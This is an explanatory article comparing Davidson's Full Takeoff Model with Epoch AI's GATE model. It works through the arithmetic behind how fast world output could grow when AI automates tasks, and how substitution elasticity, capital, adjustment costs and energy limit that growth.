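# Peak growth of world output in Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE model

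## The two models and what they measure

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) and GATE are computer simulations of the world economy during a transition to advanced AI. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released the FTM in 2023. Epoch AI, the research group that had written the FTM's code, published GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. Both track gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, as AI takes over tasks that people do now. Users can run either model to estimate how fast GWP would grow at the fastest point of the transition.

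World output now grows by about 3% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as anything above 30% a year. By the long-run data in that report, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would fit that pattern, but no year on record comes close to 30%. Even 5% would be unusual by modern standards. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the five-year average last exceeded it in 1974. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites all thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. However, they were not prompted to think about AI, and growth could average less than 5% over eighty years even if it were extreme in one of them.

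### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The central quantity in the FTM is effective compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) multiplied by the efficiency of the software. FLOP are the single arithmetic steps that a chip carries out, and better algorithms get more out of each one. In his 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson supposes that one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

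Each time step begins with the largest AI training run in the world. The model multiplies the dollars spent on the run by the FLOP each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software. From the result, it estimates the share of cognitive tasks that an AI with that much training could do. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20% of tasks with 10^32 FLOP of training and all of them with 10^36, measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench. The model weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

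The distance between those two marks is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson sets it at four orders of magnitude, or ten-thousandfold, and considers anything from one to eight plausible. Nobody has measured the gap, so he relies on limited evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Correlations between brain size and IQ in humans suggest about two. If the hardest tasks require training on work that takes months rather than seconds, the gap would be more than five. The gap matters a good deal for growth because it helps determine how many years the gains from automation are spread over.

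In the model, an AI that can do a task replaces workers only if the world also has enough chips to run as many copies as the job requires, though this requirement rarely limits automation. The new level of automation then enters three production functions, which Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* places at the core of the model. The first produces goods and services, the second better chips, and the third better algorithms. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute in a formula where scarce inputs limit total output.

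These functions determine how much compute is available for the next step. In the historical data that Davidson fitted, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software he uses 1.25 doublings, half the figure from image-recognition data, because he thinks progress towards general AI is slower than progress on a narrow test with quick feedback. Higher output also increases compute, because the training budget is a share of GWP. If GWP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The next run is then bigger, AI can do more tasks, and the loop repeats faster.

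Open Philanthropy's summary compares the FTM with and without this loop. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with rising human investment alone, and about five years when AI also does a growing share of the research and production.

### One step of GATE

GATE contains much the same loop. The model, which Epoch AI set out in *GATE* (2025), divides GWP among consumption, ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, and AI. The AI spending goes to chips and to research on better chips and algorithms. Chips and algorithms together make up a stock of effective compute, part of which is used for training.

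In GATE, training compute accumulates as if it all went into a single, continuous training run. This is false, as Epoch AI says in its documentation, but the error is small because compute grows so fast that the latest additions far exceed everything before them. The share of tasks AI can do depends on the logarithm of the total. It stays flat up to a threshold, then rises linearly until AI can do every task. By default, this happens at 10^36.5 FLOP, close to Davidson's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures derive from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague, who estimated training requirements partly by analogy with the human brain and with evolution.

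GATE also has an effective FLOP gap, which users enter as a fraction. The formula in the documentation divides the number of orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation by the number between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and 100% automation. The accompanying text defines the lower end of the gap slightly differently, as the point where automation starts to rise. The default of 55% equals about six orders of magnitude, two more than Davidson's best guess.

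The rest of the effective compute runs AI workers. Each needs at least 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. AI workers and people together supply labour, which combines with capital to produce GWP. GWP is then divided again among consumption, capital and AI.

### Where the models part

Investment in the FTM follows schedules set by Davidson rather than choices made within the model. Spending speeds up after a "wake-up", when the world notices what AI is worth. This happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, or 3% according to a footnote in the same Open Philanthropy summary. Growth in the labour and capital used for hardware research then rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in software research labour rises from about 20% to 25% a year. The largest training run also takes a rapidly rising share of the world's chips until it reaches a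 cap. Davidson set these investment assumptions, which he calls "hacky", by looking at episodes such as American defence and space research after the Second World War.

GATE instead has a planner that chooses consumption and investment to maximise the well-being a typical household gets from consumption over all future years, with a default discount rate of 5% a year. The well-being from consuming an amount c is (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), where η is 1.45 by default. A higher η makes the planner less willing to cut consumption now to have more later. Epoch AI's *GATE* paper defends using a planner as a way to avoid arbitrary choices about how AI markets will work.

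GATE uses an optimiser that searches over whole paths, whereas the FTM moves forward one step at a time. By default, GATE's planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, so investment in 2026 already reflects what AI will be able to do in 2035. Real investors lack this foresight, and Epoch AI warns that simulated investment near the start of a run can look quite different from today's.

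The models also differ in how they treat total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the FTM it rises at a fixed rate that Davidson sets as an input, and together with a growing workforce this would make the economy grow by about 3% a year without AI. GATE holds it constant, so without AI its economy's growth rate would drift towards that of its labour force, 0.25% a year by default. This difference hardly matters when growth peaks at 30% or more. A more important limitation is that in both models AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not the rest of science and technology, which probably biases both towards slower growth.

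"Full automation" also means different things in the two models. In Davidson's FTM it covers only cognitive tasks, while in GATE it covers all labour, including manual work, and Epoch AI treats robotics as no special obstacle. A fully automated economy in GATE is therefore more thoroughly automated than one in the FTM.

### Doubling times, instantaneous rates and yearly rates

Davidson gives growth both as doubling times and as instantaneous rates. An instantaneous rate is the g in e^(gt), the factor by which something has grown after t years. He prefers instantaneous rates because they can be added. For example, the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run is the sum of the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. The more familiar year-on-year rate is e^g − 1. The two rates are almost equal at 3%, but the year-on-year rate is much higher when growth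 is fast.

A doubling time of 0.7 years, which appears in the FTM's results, corresponds to an instantaneous growth rate of about 99% a year (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time, or 0.693/0.7). At that rate, output grows by a factor of e^0.99, or 2.69, over a full year, so the same economy has a year-on-year growth rate of 169%.

| | Doubling time | Instantaneous rate | Year-on-year rate |
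|---|---|---|---|
| World output at present | 23 years | 3% | 3% |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 26% | 30% |
| Output doubles every year | 1 year | 69% | 100% |
| Output doubles every 0.7 years | 0.7 years | 99% | 169% |

It is easy to slip here. The Open Philanthropy summary describes the largest training run's share of the world's chips as growing about threefold a year, "growth rate of 72%". A threefold rise is 110% in instantaneous terms and 200% year on year, so the 72% fits neither. (It corresponds to a doubling.)

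### Why neither model leads with a peak

Davidson's main result is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He drew the model's inputs at random 10,000 times. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median was 2.9 years; a tenth were below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the same quantity.

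Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI becomes able to do things, from impact takeoff, the speed at which it changes the world. Regulation or caution might keep capable systems out of the economy for decades, so that a fast capabilities takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. A slow capabilities takeoff can also lead to a fast impact takeoff, if more advanced AI meets shorter delays. In the *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson says that impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two, but he puts more trust in his forecasts of capabilities, because a forecast of GDP needs all the same assumptions plus others about physical equipment, regulation and the labour of fitting AI into businesses. For example, going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, because physical capital would run short.

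Davidson does give some measures of output. One is the time it takes GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Another comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. These measures show how abruptly growth speeds up, but not how high it goes. Growth could take the same time to rise from 5% to 20% whether it later peaked at 25% or 250%. Davidson also concentrates on the period before full automation, though growth may well be fastest afterward.

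His summary gives no peak growth rate for the FTM. Neither does the guide to the code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository, nor Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the model's online playground and the four reports that go with it. The model computes output at every step, so each run has a peak, but the repository's sensitivity analysis ranks inputs by how much they change the length of takeoff. An input that doubled the peak without changing the date of full automation would therefore rank near the bottom.

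The obstacle with GATE is reliability. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025) presents the results as growth rates at given shares of tasks automated, and says that Epoch AI designed the model for qualitative insight rather than precise prediction. According to the documentation, GATE is likely to predict poorly close to full automation and after it, which makes the peak especially unreliable if growth peaks around then. For instance, once AI can do every task in the model, training has no further use and the compute for it drops to zero, whereas real developers might well keep training systems for work that no human can do.

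## How automating tasks raises output, and what holds it back

Both models combine tasks with a constant-elasticity formula, which makes a scarce task count for more than a plentiful one. In GATE it is:

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here i labels the tasks, from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest. Tᵢ is how much of task i people and AI do in total, T is the economy's total supply of labour, and the integral sums over all the tasks. The substitution parameter ρ is negative and determines how much scarce tasks hold back the total.

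When ρ is negative and AI does an enormous amount of task i, Tᵢ^ρ is close to zero. The task then adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the total. Suppose half the tasks become unlimited and the other half stay as they were. Total labour quadruples if ρ is −0.5, but rises by only 15% if ρ is −5. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.67 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

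### The gain from moving people and the gain from abundant AI

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives a lower and an upper bound on how much automation raises output. Both follow from the formula if labour is the only input. At first, L workers are spread evenly, so every task gets L and the total is also L. AI then becomes able to do a share x of the tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets L/(1 − x). Davidson assumes AI at least matches people on the tasks it takes over, since otherwise nobody would have automated them. Every task therefore gets at least L/(1 − x), and output grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x).

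AI can also do each automated task in far greater quantity than people did. With unlimited AI, those tasks drop out of the sum, and the remaining tasks contribute (1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ shows that output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)).

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and 1.95, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. The multiple within each range depends on how many AIs the world runs. By the same reasoning, automating half of R&D tasks at least doubles annual research progress, until diminishing returns set in.

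These figures are too high for a real economy because they leave out capital. Davidson also estimates the value of the 20% case more directly. About half of the world's GDP of roughly $100 trillion goes to workers, so AI that does a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year, which is a gain of 10% rather than 25%.

The upper bound also relies on people changing jobs. The documentation for *GATE* has an example in which they don't: with ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks multiplies output by 2.25. Only the gain from abundant AI is left, 1/(1 − x)^(1/(−ρ)), or 1.5 squared. If the displaced workers could move, the factor would be 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4. (The example also leaves out capital. With GATE's own weight on labour, 2.25 becomes about 1.7.)

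### The ceiling in GATE

By default, output in GATE is proportional to T^0.65 × K^0.35, where K is physical capital. Because workers move freely between tasks and ρ is −0.65, the upper bound on T is 1/(1 − x)^2.54. Raising this to the power 0.65 shows that, with a fixed stock of capital, output can be at most 1/(1 − x)^1.65 times what it would be without automation. This limit is about 1.8 times when AI does 30% of tasks, 3.1 times at 50% and 7.3 times at 70%. GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated, so its starting figure for GWP already includes part of this gain. Relative to that figure, the limits are about 1.5, 2.6 and 6.1 times.

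At 100% the formula gives infinity, because it assumes unlimited AI. The number of AI workers in GATE is always finite, so output at full automation depends on how much compute there is to run them, as well as on physical capital.

These figures are levels of output, not growth rates. An economy that reached 50% automation and stayed there would be up to three times as rich, but automation would then stop adding to its growth. Growth depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Going from 30% to 50% automation multiplies the ceiling by 1.74. That is 74% growth if the change takes one year, 12% a year if it takes five, and less than 6% a year if it takes ten. Going from 50% to 70% in five years gives 18% a year, because each percentage point is a larger share of the remaining tasks. In general, the ceiling's instantaneous growth rate is 1.65 times the share of remaining tasks that AI automates each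 year.

With GATE's default effective FLOP gap of about six orders of magnitude, raising automation by 20 percentage points takes about 1.5 orders of magnitude more training compute, or roughly a thirtyfold increase. If the gap were half as large and ρ were unchanged, the same growth in compute would deliver those 20 points in half the time, which would double the instantaneous growth rate of the ceiling.

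### How much is known about ρ

Epoch AI took its default value of ρ from a 2019 meta-analysis by Knoblach and colleagues, which put the long-run elasticity of substitution in the aggregate economy between 0.45 and 0.87. The corresponding values of ρ are −1.22 and −0.15. Epoch AI gives their midpoint as −0.65, but it is −0.69. This error matters much less than the width of the range, so the table applies GATE's weight on labour and free movement of workers to both ends of the range and to two lower elasticities.

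| Elasticity | ρ | Ceiling at 30% automated | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 6 | 32 | 410 |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | −0.65 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.45 | −1.22 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.30 | −2.33 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.17 (GATE's lower limit) | −5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The range behind the default allows output to rise anywhere from twofold to thirtyfold when AI does half the work. Knoblach and colleagues also estimated how easily capital and labour replace each other, whereas ρ in GATE is about how easily one labour task makes up for another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the capital–labour figure is an upper bound on the task figure. When machines get cheaper, firms hand more tasks over to them, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. If they are right, GATE's default overstates how easily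 tasks replace each other. They use an elasticity of 0.3, citing a meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for that value as the mean, although other recent estimates they mention run from 0.4 to 0.7.

None of this evidence is about AI. Davidson calls the data behind his ρ value of −0.5 "weakly-relevant", and Epoch AI concedes that using a single, fixed ρ simplifies how AI and human work combine.

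Potlogea and Ho report that making ρ much more negative, which tightens bottlenecks, "typically" fails to prevent a massive acceleration in the first five years of a GATE simulation, but they give no growth rates for these runs. The appendix they cite for the calculation, D.1, gives the default ρ, the permitted range of −5 to −0.2 and the source of the estimate, but no results from a run with a lower ρ. Epoch AI also warns that values far below zero can make the solver unstable, so results from runs with the most negative ρ need the most care.

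Still, the arithmetic makes the claim plausible. If AI goes from performing 30% of tasks to 70% in five years, the ceiling on output rises by about 32% a year at GATE's default and by about 14% a year at ρ = −5. The second figure is more than four times the present growth rate, though it is not explosive growth. Growth in the ceiling stays this high because the gain from moving people doesn't depend on ρ. Workers freed by automation can move to the tasks that still limit output, however severe the bottleneck. Epoch AI describes free movement between tasks as a relatively aggressive assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

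### Baumol effects and weak links

Economists who expect slower growth usually point to Baumol effects, named after William Baumol. As automation makes some things cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs people. The slow-growing part of the economy then makes up an increasing share of output, which lowers overall growth.

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that a computer can invert a matrix at once, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after the vast majority of these links are gone, so the large gains come late. Jones still accepts that AI has improved very rapidly and will continue to do so, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

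Computers provide some of the better evidence for this view. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American private business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share fell even as its use grew rapidly, as expected with an elasticity below one.

They then ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They assume this work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3 (ρ = −2.33), GDP would rise by less than a fifth. GATE's 2.25 example uses the same formula and gives a larger rise only because it sets ρ to −0.5. The calculation also leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining labour tasks, with capital fixed, the formula would give a rise of nearly a half,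 which is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

In their full model, automation feeds back into research, and the objection becomes one about timing. In a version fitted to American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In another, where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. These numbers come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and have probably changed, since Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% by 2040 for the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because AI will be more general-purpose than Jones assumes and will automate work sooner.

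Even a few tasks that can never be automated can greatly limit growth. Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia through the night as examples. If such tasks make up 5% of the total, then by their formula, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. By default, every task in GATE can be automated.

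In June 2025, before these papers appeared, Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI responded to arguments based on Baumol effects in general. They argued that AI labour can accumulate in a way that human labour can't, and that growth can speed up greatly before AI does most tasks. They added that someone who keeps adding bottlenecks to a model until the growth disappears may just be forcing the result they want. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a low elasticity is enough to rule out much faster growth, but it doesn't address tasks that AI never learns to do.

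Coey (2026) responds more directly to Jones and Tonetti in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but Coey argues that real firms would have strong reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, a feature GATE already has. He admits that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

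The two sides differ even more about the pace of automation than about ρ. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI and other machines at first take over 1.7% of the remaining labour tasks each year, or 4% in the computer version, and the pace then picks up. The 1.7% is based on the historical record, which they reconstructed by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each period. Going from 50% to 70% automation in five years means taking over about 10% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, GATE's ceiling rises by 18% a year, or by 10% with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. With GATE's own ρ, the ceiling rises by 7% a year if machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks annually, and by less than 3% if they take over 1.7%.

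## How capital and physical limits set the pace

The ceilings in the last section hold capital fixed and show how far scarce human work limits output. Once AI can do all the work that can be automated in a model, machines, buildings and chips limit output instead of people. The FTM and GATE treat capital very differently, and this is the structural difference that matters most for the peak.

### A ceiling in the FTM, none in GATE

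In the FTM, only physical capital can do a fixed share of the economy's tasks. AI can design a house and direct its construction, but building it still takes cranes and concrete. The amount of capital therefore limits output, however many AIs there are. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson offers a "wild guess" that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise GDP about sixfold without additional capital. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of about fourfold.

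Both figures fit a constant-elasticity formula, with its own ρ, that combines capital and cognitive labour. If capital's initial share of output is a, then as cognitive labour grows without limit, its term drops out and output rises by a factor of a^(1/ρ). The full report sets capital's share at one half, which gives a ceiling of 4 if ρ is −0.5 and 5.7 if ρ is −0.4. This formula is inferred from the arithmetic, since Davidson doesn't derive either ceiling where he states it. He concedes that one half is too high a share for cognitive labour in the world economy, which makes it too low for capital. With a capital share of 0.6, the ceilings would fall to 2.8 and 3.6.

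GATE has a different production function:

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

Y is output, A is total factor productivity, and T and K are labour and physical capital, as before. F stands for inputs in fixed supply, such as land, and its weight μ is zero by default. With α at 0.35, a thousandfold rise in T multiplies output by 1,000^0.65, or 89, even if capital stays fixed. The table compares the two formulas with capital fixed, counting only cognitive labour in the FTM and all labour in GATE.

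| Rise in labour supply | FTM, ρ = −0.5 | FTM, ρ = −0.4 | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 3.9 | 20 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 4.9 | 89 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7,900 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 5.7 | no limit |

GATE's formula amounts to an elasticity of exactly one between labour and capital. However, the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Epoch AI borrowed for labour tasks is really an estimate of this elasticity, and it favours a ceiling like the FTM's. The height of that ceiling is very uncertain. With a capital share of one half, it could be anywhere from 1.8 to about 100.

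### Why growth can spike and then fall

Near its ceiling, the FTM's output is proportional to capital. Doubling the number of AIs then adds almost nothing, while doubling the factories and machines doubles output. Capital grows by whatever the world saves, less what wears out, so the growth rate of output settles at:

saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Round numbers from the *GATE* paper illustrate this, though the calculation is not a run of either model. World output starts at $110 trillion and capital at $450 trillion. The world saves 27% of its output, and 6% of capital wears out each year. If abundant AI raises output sixfold, output is 1.47 times capital, and growth is 0.27 × 1.47 − 0.06, an instantaneous rate of about 34% a year, or 40% year on year. With a fourfold rise, these rates are only 20% and 23%. Whether lasting growth counts as explosive therefore depends on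 which of Davidson's two figures is used.

The starting stock of capital also affects growth. Epoch AI estimated this stock at $450 trillion by dividing annual saving by the depreciation rate, which is correct only for an economy that isn't growing. If capital has been growing at 3% a year, adjusting the calculation for that growth gives about $330 trillion, and the sixfold case then grows at 48% a year.

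Output can grow much faster before output per unit of capital reaches its ceiling, because growth then comes from both the increase in capital and the rise in output per unit of capital. If AI raises output per unit of capital sixfold at a steady pace over five years, this alone adds 36% a year. By the end of the fifth year, capital is growing at 34%, so output is growing at about 69%, fast enough to double in a year. Growth then halves because output per unit of capital has reached its ceiling and stops rising.

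The FTM's curve bends more gradually than this. With a capital share of one half and ρ at −0.5, a 1% increase in AI labour at first raises output by 0.5%. When the ratio of AI labour to capital is a hundred times higher, the gain is 0.09%, and at a thousand times it is 0.03%. In GATE, the gain stays at 0.65%.

Davidson's summary also suggests that growth in the FTM should peak close to full automation and soon slow to a pace limited by capital, unless delays in deploying AI spread out the jump in output. With his best-guess requirements, the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AIs by the time it trains the first one, or nearly 3,000 for every worker alive today. If they all produced goods and services, output would already be at 90% to 96% of its ceiling.

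### GATE's brakes

Since GATE has no ceiling on what labour can add, other parts of the model have to slow growth down. The first is an adjustment cost on physical capital. Installing new capital I_k costs:

I_K = I_k + a_K · I_k² ÷ (2K)

The second term is the waste from hurrying, and a_K is one year by default. If the world spends an amount equal to its capital stock on new capital in a year, then under the formula 73% of the spending becomes capital and 27% is wasted. In its table of parameters, Epoch AI puts the loss at about 70%, apparently confusing the part wasted with the part kept.

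Chips have a steeper version of the same cost. If Q is the world's stock of computing power and H is how much of it a dollar buys, then adding I_q dollars' worth of chips costs:

I_Q = Q ÷ (χ · a_Q · H) × [(a_Q · I_q · H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ is 4 by default, and a_Q is two years. With an exponent of 2, this would be the formula for ordinary capital. The next table gives the average cost of each new unit as a multiple of its cost without hurry.

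| Added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 39 |

About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year, so even keeping it constant costs 2.3 times the basic price. These costs lower peak growth because they make it worthwhile to spread construction over more years. They also lower growth after the peak, because an economy has to keep building fast to keep growing fast. In the sixfold illustration, the adjustment cost on capital alone would cut lasting growth from 34% to 28%.

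The evidence for the cost on capital comes from periods of ordinary growth. One of Epoch AI's sources, a study of British data from 1970 to 2000, put a_K between one and three years, so the default is at the mild end of that range. No country tried to double its capital in a year during that period. For chips, Epoch AI cites a study of 635 factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. That supports the two-year timescale, but the exponent of 4 is a judgement.

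GATE also caps how efficient hardware and software can become. Hardware can improve at most 100,000-fold from its 2025 level. The software limit is 10,000-fold in the paper's table and 100,000-fold in the text below it. Progress slows well before the cap because its rate is proportional to the orders of magnitude left. With a 10,000-fold cap, software that is a hundred times better than at the start improves at half the rate it would without a cap.

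The software cap may well affect the peak. With the default settings, full automation requires at least six orders of magnitude more effective compute a year than the world had for running AI in 2025, even if AI makes up for smaller training runs by computing for longer on each task. Under the tighter cap, software can supply only four of these orders of magnitude, and the last comes slowly. A lower cap therefore delays full automation and flattens the growth around it. After that, both caps end growth from better technology, leaving only growth from building more. Epoch AI calls the software cap "highly speculative" and lets users set it from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

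The heat limit is too far off to affect the peak. Because computers give off heat, GATE has usable computation level off at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which corresponds to chips at their estimated physical limit using 1% of the energy the Earth radiates. Even with hardware at its cap, that much computing power would cost about $2 quadrillion before adjustment costs, or 18 times the world's present annual output. With software at its 10,000-fold cap, that computing power could run more than 500 million AI workers for each human worker, all on the hardest task. Once the limit binds, labour stops growing, and doubling output takes about seven times as much capital. With productivity constant, growth then falls towards zero.

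Between full automation and that distant point, the supply of human workers no longer limits GATE's economy, because it can build both of the inputs that matter, AI workers and capital. Doubling both doubles output, so growth can continue at a steady rate, which economists call AK growth. Epoch AI notes that models of this kind often predict a plateau in growth after full automation, and that including AI's effect on the rest of science would test whether the plateau is real.

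By default, land and natural resources place no limit on GATE's economy, because the fixed factor F is switched off. Switching it on would change both the peak and the plateau. At the highest permitted weight, 0.3, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies output by 11 instead of 89. Multiplying both labour and capital by ten would raise output only fivefold, so steady growth from adding labour and capital alone would be impossible.

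### Software that outruns the economy

Davidson expects software to improve extremely quickly around the time AI can do every cognitive task. In the FTM's online playground, the line for software goes "almost vertical". AI workers do the research in the model, and better software lets the same chips run more of them at once, so software progress can speed up without new chip factories. Davidson thinks the first doubling of software efficiency after AI can do every cognitive task would take a month or less. He gives about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", in which progress keeps speeding up on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow this progress.

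Output lags behind AI progress because capital limits the production of goods far more tightly than it limits research. Davidson guesses that, with no new capital, unlimited AI would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise GDP only sixfold. If the world already has a hundred times its original supply of cognitive labour and software then improves another thousandfold, GDP rises by only a fifth with ρ at −0.5.

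In GATE, a software explosion would speed up growth across the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho define such an explosion as several orders of magnitude of improvement in a year, and say that it would require economic growth of, for instance, more than 1,000% a year. Under GATE's production function, software that becomes a hundred times better in a year after full automation gives the economy a hundred times as much labour. Even with no new capital, output rises twentyfold, which is growth of 1,900%.

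Paying for the research is just as hard, because GATE measures research input in dollars instead of AI workers. Software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year on a research budget of $5 billion, and that rate is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.14. Even if there were no cap and ideas didn't get harder to find, a hundredfold improvement in the first year would take about $3.5 quadrillion, over thirty times annual world output.

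Neither treatment is obviously right. The FTM lets AI systems improve themselves while the rest of the economy lags behind, which seems plausible for work done entirely on computers. But GATE's link between software and output is hard to believe at these speeds, because software alone can't do physical work such as construction.

### How fast capital could reproduce itself

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists physical bottlenecks in production among the key open questions about explosive growth. Besiroglu later coordinated the work on GATE, which represents much of the effect of these bottlenecks through adjustment costs.

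A more direct test came in *The AI industrial explosion*, a series on the forum LessWrong whose first part was revised in May 2026. It uses American input–output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these the author calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, all output were reinvested, and technology stayed the same. With factories running at emergency levels, the economy could grow at an instantaneous rate of 79% a year, doubling in under eleven months. The author says this is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one in a 2025 paper by Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

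People would consume some of that output, and with moderate saving it would double in about two years, growing 35% a year. This is close to the growth rate in the sixfold illustration above, but it requires much more saving. Reinvesting everything in that illustration would give 141% growth, or 92% if output per unit of capital rose fourfold instead. The input–output figure is lower than both and corresponds to output per unit of capital of roughly 3.5 times today's level, which is closer to Davidson's fourfold ceiling than to his sixfold one. The comparison is rough because the fast-growing economy in the calculation makes mostly machinery and metals.

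The calculation does not support GATE's lack of a ceiling on growth. Even when labour is free, the stock of physical capital still limits growth. This result is partly built in, because an input–output table fixes the amount of each input needed per unit of output, so labour cannot replace materials such as steel, however skilled it is. GATE errs in the other direction by allowing too much substitution.

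Neither model includes robots, but they are a smaller obstacle than one might expect. *The AI industrial explosion* assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Because a robot that works around the clock puts in over four times a person's hours, replacing every worker in the world would take about 820 million robots. These would cost $25 trillion, or 5% to 6% of GATE's starting capital. At ten times that price, which is closer to what such robots cost now, they would cost more than half of that capital. Even with robots and computing both ten times as expensive, the economy in the calculation doubles in just over two years.

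These prices assume mass production, which would first have to be built up. A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* expects new kinds of robots to create shortages of parts that were never scarce before. Such shortages would delay the rise to peak growth more than they would lower the rate the economy could eventually sustain.

Energy is a more serious constraint. A comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* points out that solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. An economy running only on solar power could therefore grow by at most 100% a year unless it used less electricity per unit of output. That limit is well above the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but reaching it would require putting all the electricity into making more panels. If a fifth of the electricity went to panels, capacity would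 grow by about 20% a year, which is below the threshold. *The AI industrial explosion* also finds slower growth on solar or nuclear power than on fossil fuels, and estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points.

GATE omits most of this. Its heat limit restricts how much energy computers can use in the very long run, but the model doesn't represent how fast people can build power stations. Epoch AI names electricity as a constraint that GATE's adjustment costs don't fully capture.

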